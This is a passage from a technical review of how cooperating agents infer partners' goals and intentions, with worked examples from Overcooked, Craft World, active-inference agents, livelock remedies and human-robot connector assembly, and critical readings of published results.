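In their simulations, Dann and colleagues also assume that the other agent, when it has several goals, pursues the most valuable inferred goal first. It turns to the next when that goal's expected value falls below a threshold, because the agent has either achieved the goal or can no longer do so.

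This can work even when the inferred goals are wrong. A stick and a plank both require wood, so an agent that mistakes one goal for the other can still foresee competition for the wood.

Dann and colleagues tested the method in Craft World, a grid in which agents collect wood, grass and iron and turn them into goods worth a point each. They used ten scenarios, four kinds of partner and 500 random layouts for each combination. The averages below are calculated from their published scores. The scoring rule differs between rows, so the averages can be compared only within a row.

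| Setting | What counts as the score | Ignores the other agent | Infers its goals | Knows its goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Own points | 2.62 | 3.69 | 3.98 |
| Cooperative | Both agents' points | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.38 |
| Adversarial | Own points minus the other's | 0.96 | 1.66 | 1.74 |

Inferring a partner's goals gave about three quarters of the benefit of knowing them in the neutral and cooperative settings, and about nine tenths in the adversarial one. It beat ignoring the partner in all 40 combinations of scenario and partner, and beat knowing the goals in nine of them. The agent that knew the goals assumed that its partner would pursue all of them at once in the most efficient way, and some partners did not. Knowing a partner's goals is therefore of limited use without a reasonable idea of how the partner pursues them.

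One partner in these tests was a simple learned agent that ignored the others. It usually scored worst, but in one cooperative scenario it formed the best pair with the agent that knew its goals. Dann and colleagues think it was easy to help because it was easy to predict. Being predictable hurt it in an adversarial scenario, where the agent that knew its goals could obstruct it.

The method tends to fail when the true goal is missing from the list of candidates. In a neutral scenario where the partner wanted only sticks and the list contained only cloth and planks, the agent averaged 3.26 points, compared with 4.54 for the agent that knew the goal. It still outscored the agent that ignored its partner (2.61), probably because of the shared need for wood. Each decision took around 4.5 seconds on a desktop processor, almost all of it spent simulating futures, which may be acceptable in a warehouse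 but is slow for two cooks in a narrow kitchen.

### Switching between prepared specialists

An agent can avoid this delay by preparing its responses in advance. Developers often train a single policy with many simulated partners and hope that it learns to adapt to each. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue that such a policy tends to learn behaviour that works passably with every partner.

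They illustrate this with a signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and picks one of four letters, and Bob guesses the number from the letter. A correct guess earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Either player can also bail out for 0 points, and Bob learns the true number after every round. If Alice uses a different letter for each number, there are 24 possible codes. A blind guess loses half a point on average, so if Bob has not learned to remember earlier rounds, he does best by always bailing out. If he keeps track, he can bail out the first time he sees each of three letters, deduce the fourth and win nearly all the remaining rounds, for a total of about 13. A training process that improves a policy in small steps can easily get stuck at the cautious strategy, because guessing gains points on average only once the policy has also learned to remember.

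Ni and colleagues' solution is to train several specialists and choose among them during play:

1. Train a varied pool of partners, here by giving each one random extra rewards for events such as picking up a plate.
2. Sort the partners into clusters. Two pairs of agents count as similar if they score almost as well after swapping partners as they did before.
3. Train one best-response policy for each cluster.
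4. Train a network for each cluster to predict a partner's next interaction, such as taking an onion from the pile, and train a general network on all the clusters together.
5. During play, find the cluster network whose predictions have been closest to those of the general network, and use that cluster's specialist. Repeat this at every time step.

In the signalling game, the specialists did about as well as the single generalist policy when the training pool was small, and better as it grew. Ni and colleagues then compared the two approaches in seven Overcooked kitchens, using ten partners for training and ten new ones for testing. The specialists matched or beat the generalist in six of the seven kitchens when agents could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it. These counts include ties, and the exact scores appear only in graphs, so the results support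 a gain on average rather than a large gain in every kitchen. In a harder kitchen, both approaches improved as the researchers raised the number of training partners from 5 to 75, but the specialists improved more.

In two further tests, performance generally rose when the agent based its choice on a longer stretch of the partner's past behaviour, and it fell when the agent reconsidered its choice less often. However, the test partners were policies with fixed weights, so their basic style did not change during a game. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that using a long history would slow the agent's response to a partner whose style does change.

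Most of the computation happens before play. For each kitchen, training on a graphics processor took about two hours for the pool, one to two hours for each specialist, and one to three hours for the prediction networks. The method is weakest with a partner unlike any in the pool, because the agent has to pick one of its specialists even if none is suitable. An unsuitable choice is hard to notice because the selection rule compares one network's predictions with another's and never checks them directly against what the partner did.

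### Searching through both agents' actions

The specialists respond to a style of play and do not represent what a particular partner knows. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) built an agent that keeps its beliefs about its own position and the world separate from its beliefs about the partner's position and what the partner believes about the world. It can therefore represent a partner who is mistaken or who lacks information the agent has.

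The agent plans by searching a tree in which the two agents' actions alternate:

1. List the actions the partner might take, and estimate how likely each is given the partner's presumed beliefs and goals.
2. For each of them, update your own beliefs about the world and list your own possible actions.
3. Predict what you would observe after each pair of actions.
4. Predict what the partner would observe, and update your model of its beliefs.
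5. Work back from the ends of the tree, weight each outcome by its probability and choose your best action.

The agent ranks its actions by *expected free energy*, G, and prefers low values:

G = E[−ln P(o | C) − D(Q(s | o) ‖ Q(s))] + E[G at the next step]

Here o is an observation the agent expects, and P(o | C) is high for observations that fit the agent's preferences C. The term D measures how much the observation would change the agent's beliefs about the world, from Q(s) to Q(s | o). An action therefore scores well if it leads towards the goal or if the agent would learn from it.

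Pitliya and colleagues tested plan revision in two tasks on a grid of nine cells. In the first, two agents start in opposite corners and have to swap places. The shortest path for both runs through the centre, where they get permanently stuck if they meet. Two agents without theory of mind got stuck there. When one of them could model the other, it expected its partner to take the centre and went round the edge. In the second task, both agents knew of one apple in a corner. Without partner modelling, both went for it and only one got it. With partner modelling, one agent left the known apple to its partner, searched elsewhere and found another.

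These are demonstrations more than tests, since each result is a single illustrated run without statistics. The second apple also involved some luck, because apples appeared at random. The agent knew its partner's goals from the start, so it didn't have to infer them, which is the hardest part of the problem. The computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of agents. Even in the swapping task, each agent has nine possible actions, so there are 81 combinations per step and more than half a million sequences over the three steps the agent looks ahead. Pitliya and colleagues keep the search manageable by dropping unlikely branches.

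Only one agent in each pair had theory of mind. If both had it and each expected the other to take the centre, both might have gone round the edge. That would be harmless on some routes, but in a tighter space two agents that both give way can block each other.

### When both partners give way

Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor with just enough room to pass. Both are on the north side. Each predicts that the other will continue straight ahead, so each moves to the south side. They face each other again, make the same prediction and move back. Each robot chose a best response to its prediction every time, but its move made the other robot's prediction false.

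This is a *livelock*, in which agents keep acting but make no progress, unlike a *deadlock*, in which they cannot act at all. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) gives the example of two storage machines that need the same shelf and each retreat to let the other in. It adds that some livelocks are hard to recognise because agents can keep making different avoiding moves without ever returning to an earlier position. Wang and colleagues observed a simple livelock in their kitchens, where two cooks stepped left and right in unison and never got past each other.

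Two robots that block each other can get past by moving aside at random. If each moves aside with probability p, they pass when exactly one moves, which has probability 2p(1 − p). This is zero at p = 1. They need between five and six attempts on average at p = 0.9, and two at p = 0.5. Wu and colleagues similarly had their cooks move at random when they had no sub-task. Without this, the simpler types often got stuck and blocked each other.

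**A penalty for abandoned intentions.** An agent can also be given a penalty for switching, so that it changes plans only when the new plan is better than its current one by some margin. For example, suppose one of the cooks with softened beliefs from the previous section sees its partner take three onion actions and then one stray tomato action. The cook now gives tomato soup a probability of 0.81 and onion soup 0.19. If helping with the right soup is worth 1 and helping with the wrong one is worth 0, the expected gain from switching to tomato soup is 0.62, so a penalty of 0.7 would keep the cook on onion soup. If the partner really has switched, a second tomato action raises the expected gain to 0.76 and the cook follows. The penalty therefore filters out a single misleading action but delays a justified switch by one step. With a penalty of 0.8, the cook would never switch, because softening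 caps its belief at about 0.88.

A penalty helps the robots in the corridor less. If both have the same penalty and it is high enough to stop them moving aside, they stand face to face, in deadlock instead of livelock. It helps only if the penalties differ or if chance plays a part. *Efficiency and Stability in a Process of Teams Formation* (2021) contains a related mathematical result about agents that join and leave teams that carry out projects. If the penalty for leaving a project is high enough, the process settles in the long run on the arrangements with the most projects. This result concerns team membership, so it is only an analogy for steps in a shared plan.

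A robot that remembers its last few moves can notice that it keeps undoing them and try something else, such as standing still. This does not work for livelocks in which the agents never repeat a position, where the robot would have to track whether it is getting closer to its goal. Bayesian Delegation has a similar safeguard, in which cooks can give way to each other as long as the group makes net progress on one of the sub-tasks.

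Partners can settle in advance who adapts to whom. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model agents that change the same files or servers at the same time. In one example, an agent repairs several services that are running faulty software, while another agent copies one of those services for a trial release just before the repair reaches it. Both report success, but the copy still contains the fault. CoAgent ranks the agents when they start. If an agent's work conflicts with something a later-ranked agent has already read, the system notifies the later-ranked agent, which decides whether the change matters and redoes only the steps that depended on it. Because only the later-ranked agent adjusts, two agents cannot keep revising their work in response to each other.

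On ten tasks with many such conflicts, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another, and its accuracy was within 5 per cent of that of the sequential runs. Agents without coordination passed only 13 per cent of trials. However, the ranking is a small prior agreement, which strangers who meet in a corridor may not have.

### Rules for keeping or dropping an intention

Before any of these remedies applies, an agent needs some view of when it should reconsider at all. Bratman's work on planning is the usual starting point. He holds that an agent with limited time should treat its intentions as stable, so that it does not have to decide everything afresh at every moment, but also as revocable. Leask, in *GROVE*, a doctoral thesis on how artificial agents should revise their intentions, reviews the rules that computer scientists have drawn from this idea. They distinguish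 three degrees of commitment:

- *Blind* commitment: keep an intention until you believe you have achieved it.
- *Single-minded* commitment: also drop it if it has become impossible.
- *Open-minded* commitment: also drop it if it no longer serves any of your goals.

Leask illustrates the reasons for revision with a rover that collects rocks on Mars. The rover should give up on a rock that turns out to be the tip of a buried boulder. If another rock accidentally falls into the collection bin, the rover should drop its intention to put it there, because it is already there. If a rock falls on the ground instead, the rover should keep its goal but change its plan and pick the rock up. A partner's actions create the same situations. A cook going to get a plate should turn back if its partner has just fetched one, but should look for another route if its partner is standing in the way.

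In Leask's account, an agent should drop even a half-finished intention if an incompatible alternative is now preferable, taking into account the progress already made. Penalizing abandoned intentions conflicts with this unless the penalty represents a real loss, as it often does in joint work. For example, a cook who turns back wastes the steps it has taken and may also spoil the plan of a partner who was counting on the plate.

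GROVE applies these rules by listing the ways an agent could interleave the steps of its plans, discarding those the agent could not carry out, and committing to the one the agent prefers. Because the list can be enormous, a limited version examines only a sample of it.

How often an agent should reconsider its plan depends on how fast its surroundings change. Leask describes experiments by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff, who varied how committed the agent was to its plan and how fast its surroundings changed. In most cases, agents that dropped impossible intentions at once did better than blindly committed ones. The most effective agents reconsidered in response to particular kinds of change. In later experiments, Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge also found that reconsidering helps more in fast-changing surroundings. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald give the general principle that an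 agent should stop to think again only if it expects the improvement in its plan to be worth more than the time it spends thinking.

Researchers developed these rules mainly for single agents, and a partner complicates them. A cook's partner is part of its surroundings, so those surroundings change faster if the partner constantly revises its plan. By the logic of the experiments, the cook should then reconsider its own plan more often, which gives the partner more reason to do the same. Frequent revision also makes an agent harder to predict. For example, Dann and colleagues' simulations will forecast poorly if the other agent gives up goals it could still achieve.

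Revising a plan also does not undo what others have already done because of the old one. *When the Plan Changes* (2026) makes this point about teams of agents that receive new objectives halfway through a task. When one agent's plan changes, its teammates may not know about it and may still be doing the jobs they took on earlier, and some commitments must be kept despite the change. If a cook switches from onion to tomato soup while its partner is bringing an onion, the partner will keep bringing it until the cook's behaviour reveals the switch.

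## Coordinating at the level of goals and of intentions

If a cook switches from onion soup to tomato soup, it no longer needs the onion its partner is bringing, but it still needs a plate. A cook can therefore change its goal without changing its intention, and it may change its intention many times while making the same soup. *Hierarchical* models keep separate beliefs about goals and intentions and use each to inform the other.

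### Why separate levels can help

Making one onion soup involves at least nine intentions: fetching each of three onions, putting each in the pot, fetching a plate, taking out the soup and delivering it. Evidence about the goal can build up over all nine, but evidence about an intention is out of date once the partner completes that step. An observer that tracks goals and intentions separately can therefore revise its belief about the partner's goal more slowly than its belief about the next step.

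Beliefs about goals also narrow down the intentions. For a goal g and an intention i, the expected probability of the intention is:

P(i) = Σ P(i | g) P(g)

Suppose a cook gives tomato soup a probability of 0.7 and onion soup 0.3, and splits each soup's probability equally between fetching its vegetable and fetching a plate. Fetching a tomato then has a probability of 0.35, fetching an onion 0.15 and fetching a plate 0.5. Fetching a plate ranks highest because both soups need one, so the cook can do something useful before choosing a soup.

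A model needs separate levels for goals and intentions to express simply that partners should make the same soup but divide the steps. It also needs a rule that treats the two levels differently.

Schröder and colleagues give a further reason, which is computing time. An agent seldom needs to reconsider what its partner generally knows or prefers, so it can use a slow calculation when it does. It has to reconsider the division of jobs more often, and its partner's movements all the time, so those calculations must be fast. They propose an agent with a separate level for each of these three tasks. The upper levels mostly check whether the partner is behaving as expected and start a longer calculation only when it is not. The agent's planner can also narrow the question. If the plan depends only on whether the partner is heading for the tomatoes or the onions, the agent can ignore every other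 destination. Schröder and colleagues were still building the agent when they published the design in August 2025, so they had no results for it.

### A cook with two layers

In HAICA (hierarchical active inference for collaborative agents), the model by Pöppel and colleagues, each cook holds two sets of beliefs about *itself*. Its goal layer contains a probability for each soup, and its intention layer contains one for each possible next step: picking up an item, putting one down, using a pot, delivering a soup, handing an item over, or waiting.

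Each layer receives two kinds of information at every time step:

- *Top-down prediction* concerns what the cook ought to be doing. The goal layer gets it from the current orders, and the intention layer gets it from the goal layer, which lists the steps each soup requires.
- *Bottom-up evidence* concerns what fits the situation. The intention layer gets it from the kitchen, which determines what the cook can do now. The goal layer gets it from the cook's current intentions, since a cook about to fetch a tomato is probably better placed to make tomato soup.

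The order of the steps comes from ruling out those that are currently impossible, not from the goal layer. For example, a cook with empty hands cannot deliver a soup, and a cook holding an onion cannot pick up a plate. Most of these checks give an intention a score of 1 if it is possible and 0 if it is not. Waiting always gets about 0.08, so that a cook waits only when it has nothing better to do.

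Pöppel and colleagues refined some of the scores by hand so that a cook prefers pots that are nearby and pots that already contain ingredients. A cook is also less likely to hand over an item if its partner is holding something or if it could use the item itself. These rules include some knowledge about how to work with a partner, which matters for the results below.

The cook combines its information by taking weighted averages. The weight, or *gain*, is the fraction of the distance that a belief moves towards a new value. At a gain of 0 the belief stays where it is, at 0.5 it moves halfway, and at 1 it adopts the new value completely. If P is the cook's previous belief, T the top-down information and E the bottom-up information, the cook first calculates:

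P⁺ = P + 0.5 (T − P)

P⁻ = P + 0.5 (E − P)

P⁺ is now its prediction and P⁻ its evidence. A cook that ignores its partner would then combine the two:

P_new = P⁺ + K (P⁻ − P⁺)

The gain K changes from step to step:

K = F / (F + π), where F = −Σ P⁺ ln P⁻ and π = ln(1 / var(P⁻ − P⁺))

F is large when the cook's prediction is vague or when the evidence gives little probability to what the cook predicted, and π is large when the prediction and the evidence are close. The cook therefore relies more on the evidence when its prediction is uncertain or wrong.

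### Belief resonance and the susceptibility parameter

To take its partner into account, a cook adds one step. It infers a set of probabilities Q for the partner's goal or intention, using the softened updates described earlier, and moves its own prediction towards Q before checking the evidence:

P′ = P⁺ + s (Q − P⁺)

P_new = P′ + K (P⁻ − P′)

Pöppel and colleagues call the first of these steps *belief resonance*, by analogy with the idea that seeing someone move activates parts of the brain involved in making the same movement. When the *susceptibility parameter* s is 0, the cook ignores its partner, and when s is 1, it replaces its own prediction with what it believes its partner is trying to do. A confident inference has more effect than a vague one, because a Q that spreads its probability evenly favours no option over the others.

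Both the preprint and the journal version print the second formula with the difference reversed, as P′ − P⁻, which taken literally would move the cook away from the evidence. The order given here matches the model's basic update, which the formula should reduce to when s = 0. It also fits the stated purpose of checking the partner's influence against what is possible.

Suppose a cook is undecided between fetching a tomato and fetching a plate. Its partner is probably going for a plate, and something is blocking the cook's path to the plates. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the evidence be (1, 0) and fix K at 0.5.

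| | Fetch a tomato | Fetch a plate |
|---|---|---|
| The cook's own prediction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The partner's inferred intention | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| After belief resonance, with s = 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| After checking the evidence | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The cook fetches a tomato. If it had checked the evidence first, it would have reached (0.75, 0.25), and adding the partner's intention last would have changed this to (0.49, 0.51). The cook would then have gone to get plates it could not reach. The formula as printed would have given the plates 0.99.

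Checking the evidence last helps, but the cook may still choose something it cannot do. In the full model, the cook also averages the evidence with its previous belief. If it was undecided before, the evidence becomes (0.75, 0.25), and the formula for K gives about 0.23. The result is (0.44, 0.56), which again favours the blocked plates. With these numbers, the cook chooses the tomato only if its susceptibility is below about 0.19, or below about 0.13 if it adds the partner's intention last.

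After each update, the cook acts on its most probable intention and finds the shortest path to the item it needs. The path search ignores where the partner will go next, so cooks can still block each other. If a cook drops an intention before completing it, the model penalizes that intention by lowering its probability in the next update.

Belief resonance has no rule for dividing work. It makes a cook tend to adopt its partner's goal, which is often useful, but also to copy its partner's next step when a different step would often be better. If the partner is fetching the only plate they need, the cook will go to fetch one too, unless the evidence shows that another plate would be useless or out of reach.

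### Results when both cooks know the orders

Pöppel and colleagues tested pairs of cooks in five kitchens, with 20 episodes of 400 time steps for each setting. The cooks always had two randomly drawn orders. An onion soup earned 20 points and a tomato soup 15. Four of the kitchens, *asymmetric*, *cramped*, *ring* and *forced*, resemble ones in Carroll and colleagues' version of Overcooked. In the asymmetric kitchen the cooks share two pots, and in the forced kitchen one cook can reach only the ingredients and the other only the pots. In the fifth kitchen, *spacey*, either cook can fill the orders alone, but they can also split them.

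Pöppel and colleagues tried every pair of susceptibilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. When both cooks could see the orders, belief resonance hardly helped. Without it, teams averaged between 124 points in the cramped kitchen and 268.5 in the asymmetric one. The best pair of susceptibilities raised the asymmetric score to 270.5, and the only other kitchen to improve, the spacey one, also gained very little. In every kitchen, one cook in the best pair had a susceptibility of 0 or 0.1.

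Even these small gains may be due to chance, because Pöppel and colleagues picked the best pair after seeing the scores. Each average in the asymmetric kitchen had a standard error of just under 4 points. If ten settings were equally good, we would expect the best to score about 6 points above their true average by luck.

Cooks managed the ring and forced kitchens without resonance, although Pöppel and colleagues had expected it to be most useful there, since these kitchens demand the most coordination. In the forced kitchen, a cook that has an onion and cannot reach a pot can do nothing useful except hand the onion over. Its partner then uses whatever it receives. The cooks cooperate because of the layout and the list of possible intentions, and neither has to understand what the other is doing.

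The cooks also have little to learn from each other when both can see the orders. If there is one order for each soup, resonance makes them more likely to choose the same soup, although making one each might be quicker.

### Results when only one cook knows the orders

In the next test, one cook could not see the orders and treated both soups as equally likely. If each order is equally likely to be for either soup, both orders are for the same soup half the time, so a cook that guesses at the start will choose a soup nobody ordered about a quarter of the time.

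Here scores fell substantially without resonance. The best susceptibilities restored them in every kitchen except the forced one, often bringing them close to the scores of pairs in which both cooks knew the orders. The informed cook did best with a susceptibility of 0 or 0.1, while the best value for the uninformed cook ranged from 0.2 in the spacey kitchen to 0.9 in the ring. The researchers again chose these values afterwards, but chance is a less likely explanation this time because the effect was larger and the roles were consistent.

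The forced kitchen may be an exception because the cook by the pots can only cook what it receives, so knowing the orders helps it little. The cook by the ingredients does need to know which soup to make, but it can learn little about that from its partner's movements around the pots.

When both cooks had susceptibilities above 0.6, performance dropped sharply, and in the worst cases they completed no orders. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each cook knows exactly what the other believes and moves its own belief towards it, with no orders or evidence to hold it back. If d is the difference between their beliefs, then after one step it becomes:

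d_new = (1 − s₁ − s₂) d

Suppose one cook gives tomato soup a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. If both have a susceptibility of 0.8, their beliefs after one step are 0.26 and 0.74. They have swapped soups and will swap back at the next step. If both have a susceptibility of 0.3, they move to 0.66 and 0.34 and drift towards indecision. But if the first has a susceptibility of 0 and the second 0.9, they reach 0.90 and 0.82, so they agree on tomato soup after one step. In this simplified case, cooks start swapping when their susceptibilities add up to more than 1. The real cooks also respond to their orders and surroundings, so the formula cannot give the exact point at which a team fails.

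This result supports having a leader and a follower, but the cooks do not work out who should lead, because the researchers fix each cook's susceptibility in advance. A cook in a real kitchen would have to discover whether its partner knew something it did not, and adjust its own susceptibility to match. Pöppel and colleagues leave this for future work.

They also tested the alternative order of steps from the worked example, in which a cook adds its partner's intention last. With this order, teams did reasonably well only at susceptibilities near 0. In the ring, forced and cramped kitchens, most teams completed no orders if either cook's susceptibility was above 0.5. The cooks kept choosing steps that made sense for their partner but they could not carry out themselves.

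### Comparison with trained agents and with planning

Pöppel and colleagues compared their cooks with agents that Carroll and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards through repeated practice. The cooks scored only slightly lower than the trained agents in three similar kitchens and higher in the asymmetric one, where the cooks used both pots while the trained agents tended to use one. Neither group matched an optimal joint plan in the two kitchens where computing one was feasible.

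This comparison provides little evidence about the value of two layers. It involved only onion soup, so the cooks had no choice of goal and the goal layer was almost unused. The cooks also started with hand-written knowledge of the recipe, which the trained agents had to learn.

The second comparison was with Bayesian Delegation, which infers how the cooks are dividing up the sub-tasks and plans accordingly. This comparison repeated that method's original test, running each of the same nine kitchen-recipe combinations 20 times. A run counted as a success if the team finished within 100 time steps. The reported times cover both cooks' decisions and the game update.

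| Method | Success | Average time steps | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAICA without resonance | 76% | 71 | 0.02 |
| HAICA with the best susceptibilities | 89% | 61 | 0.02 |
| Bayesian Delegation, standard search | 92% | 37 | 56 |
| Bayesian Delegation, reduced search | 86% | 51 | 1.3 |
| Bayesian Delegation, minimal search | 53% | 77 | 0.27 |

With the best susceptibilities, the resonating cooks' success rate was close to Bayesian Delegation's, within the margin of error. The cooks needed far more steps, but an average run took 1.3 seconds of computing instead of 35 minutes. The fairest comparison is probably with Bayesian Delegation using a reduced search, which had about the same success rate as the cooks and needed ten fewer steps, but took about 65 times as long per step. At 1.3 seconds per step, this reduced version would still be slow for work with a person, who could make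 several movements in that time.

The 89 per cent figure comes from choosing the best susceptibilities separately for each of the nine combinations, again after the results were known. If ten settings each had a true success rate of 76 per cent and were tested in 20 runs each, the best result would average about 90 per cent by luck alone. This calculation overstates the effect of luck for tasks that the cooks almost always or almost never completed, but selecting the best settings afterwards could still account for much of the gain from 76 to 89 per cent. Only new runs with settings fixed in advance would show how much of the gain is real.

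The best settings also varied widely. In the kitchen fully divided by a counter, they were 0.8 and 1.0 when the team made two salads, but 0 and 0.3 when it made one mixed salad. High values did less harm here than in the soup kitchens because there was only one of each ingredient, so once one cook picked up the lettuce, the other could not do the same. This suggests that resonance is safest where the environment already prevents two agents from doing the same thing.

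In a typical failure of the model, one cook holds the chopped lettuce and the other holds the plate. Neither can finish the salad alone, so each puts its item down for the other. Each then picks up an item again, and the cycle repeats. Pöppel and colleagues reduced the problem by making a cook less likely to touch an item it had just put down. The model lacks a way for a cook to consider what its partner is about to do, which could have let one cook keep hold of the plate.

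These experiments show what belief resonance adds to a model that already has separate layers for goals and intentions. Because none of them removes a layer or applies resonance to only one, it remains unclear how much of the cooks' performance depends on separating goals from intentions.

### Tracking a person's intentions in a tree

*Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun et al., 2025) uses layers in a robot that assembles four electrical connectors with a person. The person chooses the order and lines up the two halves of each connector, and the robot pushes them together. The robot cannot detect when a push fails, so the person then has to take hold of it and guide it back to the right place.

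The robot therefore has to infer whether the person is working independently or wants to guide it, and where the person's hand is going. It arranges the possibilities in a tree. "Working independently" has five branches, one for each connector and one for the area where the spare parts lie. "Wanting to guide the robot" has a single branch, a hand moving towards the robot's gripper. Two cameras track the person's wrist, and the robot updates its beliefs 30 times a second.

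Each update passes information up the tree and then down again. In a smaller example with two connectors, suppose the robot initially assigns a probability of 0.8 to the person working independently. If the person is working independently, the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to them going to connector A and 0.3 to connector B. The person's hand then makes a movement that has a likelihood of 0.2 if the hand is going to A, 0.1 if it is going to B and 0.4 if it is going to the robot.

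1. *Upward:* the robot averages the likelihoods under each upper possibility, weighted by what it expected. Independent work gets 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17, and wanting to guide the robot gets 0.4.
2. *At the top:* it applies Bayes' rule. The products are 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.136 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the probability of independent work falls to 0.63.
3. *Downward:* it multiplies this by the updated probability of each connector. A gets 0.63 × 0.82, or about 0.52, and B gets 0.63 × 0.18, or about 0.11. The remaining 0.37 goes to the robot's gripper.

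Applying Bayes' rule directly to the three destinations, with starting probabilities of 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20, gives the same answer, so the tree gets no extra information from a single movement. It could make a difference over time, because a designer can assume that people change their way of working less often than their destination. Huang and colleagues instead assumed a 99 per cent chance of no change per update at both levels, which corresponds to an average of only 3.3 seconds between changes.

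To avoid reacting to brief movements, the robot acts on a predicted intention only after its probability has stayed high for a set time. It treats a connector as ready to push only after the probability that the person is working there has stayed above 0.8 for two seconds. It moves towards the person's hand once the probability that the person wants to guide the robot has stayed above 0.9 for half a second.

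The robot then switches to a second tree to check that inference. The branches are the same, but the upper level now represents whether the person is still coming towards the robot. If for more than a second the hand seems to be going to a connector or the spare parts instead, the robot concludes that it misread the movement and goes back to work. This is useful when someone reaches past the robot, or starts to reach for it and then notices nothing is wrong.

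Ten people used four versions of the system, six times each. Huang and colleagues added small random errors to the robot's pushes so that some would fail. The table gives averages per trial, and trust is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| System | Time | Failed connectors | Energy used by the person | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot works independently | 103 s | 1.84 | – | 2.6 |
| Person guides every push | 64 s | 0 | 32 J | 3.4 |
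| Intention tree | 171 s | 0 | 13 J | 3.5 |
| Intention tree with a second tree for checking | 167 s | 0 | 9 J | 4.0 |

The layered systems repaired every failure with much less physical effort than constant guidance, but they took more than twice as long. People also rated them less safe than either of the simpler systems. One participant felt unsafe because the robot was both avoiding people and trying to cooperate with them.

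Only one of these comparisons isolates a feature of the tracking. The independent robot used a single layer to track where the person was working, but it could not repair a failure. The robot that the person guided throughout did not track intentions. The study therefore did not compare the tree with a single-layer tracker that could do the same jobs.

The study does isolate the effect of the second tree. In trials where the robot misread the person at least once, adding the second tree reduced the person's energy use from 20 to 9 joules and the time from 202 to 178 seconds. Ratings of how well the robot understood whether people wanted to interact rose from 3.7 to 4.7. The sample is small, and the trials with a misreading were unevenly split, with 21 for the single tree and 33 for the pair. Still, the benefit makes sense, because a robot that has acted on a guess about someone's intention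 should keep checking the guess until the person confirms it, here by touching the robot.

In this system, the person always leads and the robot adapts. This avoids the swapping that happens when two susceptible cooks follow each other, but it would not suit a task in which the robot knew something the person did not.

### Layers that agents learn

In both systems described so far, researchers wrote the lists of goals and intentions by hand, but an agent can also learn its own layers. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, trained an Overcooked agent with a manager that watches the game and picks one of five or six "skills", and a controller that chooses movements to suit the skill. The agent also learns when to switch skills. A skill might involve going round a narrow kitchen clockwise because the partner is doing so.

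Agents like this often learn several skills that all do the same thing, which leaves the manager without a real choice. Ahmad and colleagues counter this by rewarding the controller when its behaviour under a skill z differs from its average behaviour in the same situation s:

r = KL( π(a | s, z) ‖ π(a | s) )

Here π gives the probability of each action a, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the manager uses two skills equally often. If one always moves the agent left and the other always moves it right, their average gives each direction a probability of one half, and the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. If both skills always move the agent left, the reward is zero. The agent gets this reward on top of its points for soup, and the reward's weight decreases during training.

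The researchers compared the agent with three others, all trained with the same pool of 16 partners. Fictitious Co-Play has one layer, and HiPT and DIAYN, both older methods, have two. The table shows average scores with unfamiliar partners of varying skill.

| Kitchen | Single layer (Fictitious Co-Play) | Two layers (DIAYN) | Two layers (HiPT) | Two layers (new method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 138 | 34 | 118 | 173 |
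| Asymmetric Advantages | 91 | 2 | 86 | 141 |
| Coordination Ring | 84 | 23 | 96 | 115 |
| Counter Circuit | 51 | 1 | 38 | 60 |
| Forced Coordination | 37 | 1 | 36 | 44 |

Having two layers was not enough. HiPT did worse than the single-layer agent in four of the five kitchens, and DIAYN barely delivered any soup in three. Ahmad and colleagues think DIAYN's skills reflected irrelevant details of the kitchen, while HiPT's tended to merge into one. HiPT did worse than the single-layer agent in all five kitchens when paired with a simulated partner based on recordings of people.

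The new method beat the single-layer agent by 18 to 55 per cent with the unfamiliar partners. This is the best evidence here that a layered agent can outperform a single-layer one. But the two agents also differ in their extra reward, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the layers from that of the reward. The partners also kept the same policy throughout a game, so the agent had to identify a style of play but not detect a change of goal.

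In a further test with 24 people, the new agent earned 30 to 75 per cent more than HiPT, judging by the average scores, though Ahmad and colleagues give the range as 22 to 47 per cent. They left out the single-layer agent to keep the sessions short. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which presents a related method, also reports scores for people paired with HiPT and with its own agent, PASD. Since HiPT usually did worse than the single-layer agent in simulation, outscoring HiPT does not show that people are better off with a layered partner.

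Learned skills, unlike goals, also cannot be used directly to check whether two cooks are working on the same soup. In sample games with a person, Ahmad and colleagues found that each skill went with a recognisable pattern of movement by both players. But a skill is only a number that the agent has learned to associate with a way of moving, and it does not specify a soup. HAICA's goal layer can be used for this check because it holds a probability for each soup, although someone must first list the soups.

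## Settling on a shared goal through mutual inference

Two people carrying a table into an empty room have to agree where to put it, and neither may have decided beforehand. Each can feel which way the other is pulling, but that pull may be a response to their own. If neither has a goal yet, their problem is harder than that of the uninformed cook in the previous section, whose partner already knew the orders and so had a fixed goal that the cook could infer.

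### The joint maze

*Interactive inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022) studies this situation with two simulated agents in a small maze. The agents start on opposite sides, with a red button and a blue button between them, one on each side of the centre. They succeed if they both end up at the same button. An agent can reach either button in three moves through the centre or five moves round the outside.

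Each agent divides its belief among four *joint goals*: both press red, both press blue, or they press different buttons in one of two ways. A joint goal therefore includes the agent's own part as well as its partner's. At every step, an agent goes through the same cycle:

1. It receives both agents' positions and its partner's last move.
2. It updates its belief about the joint goal.
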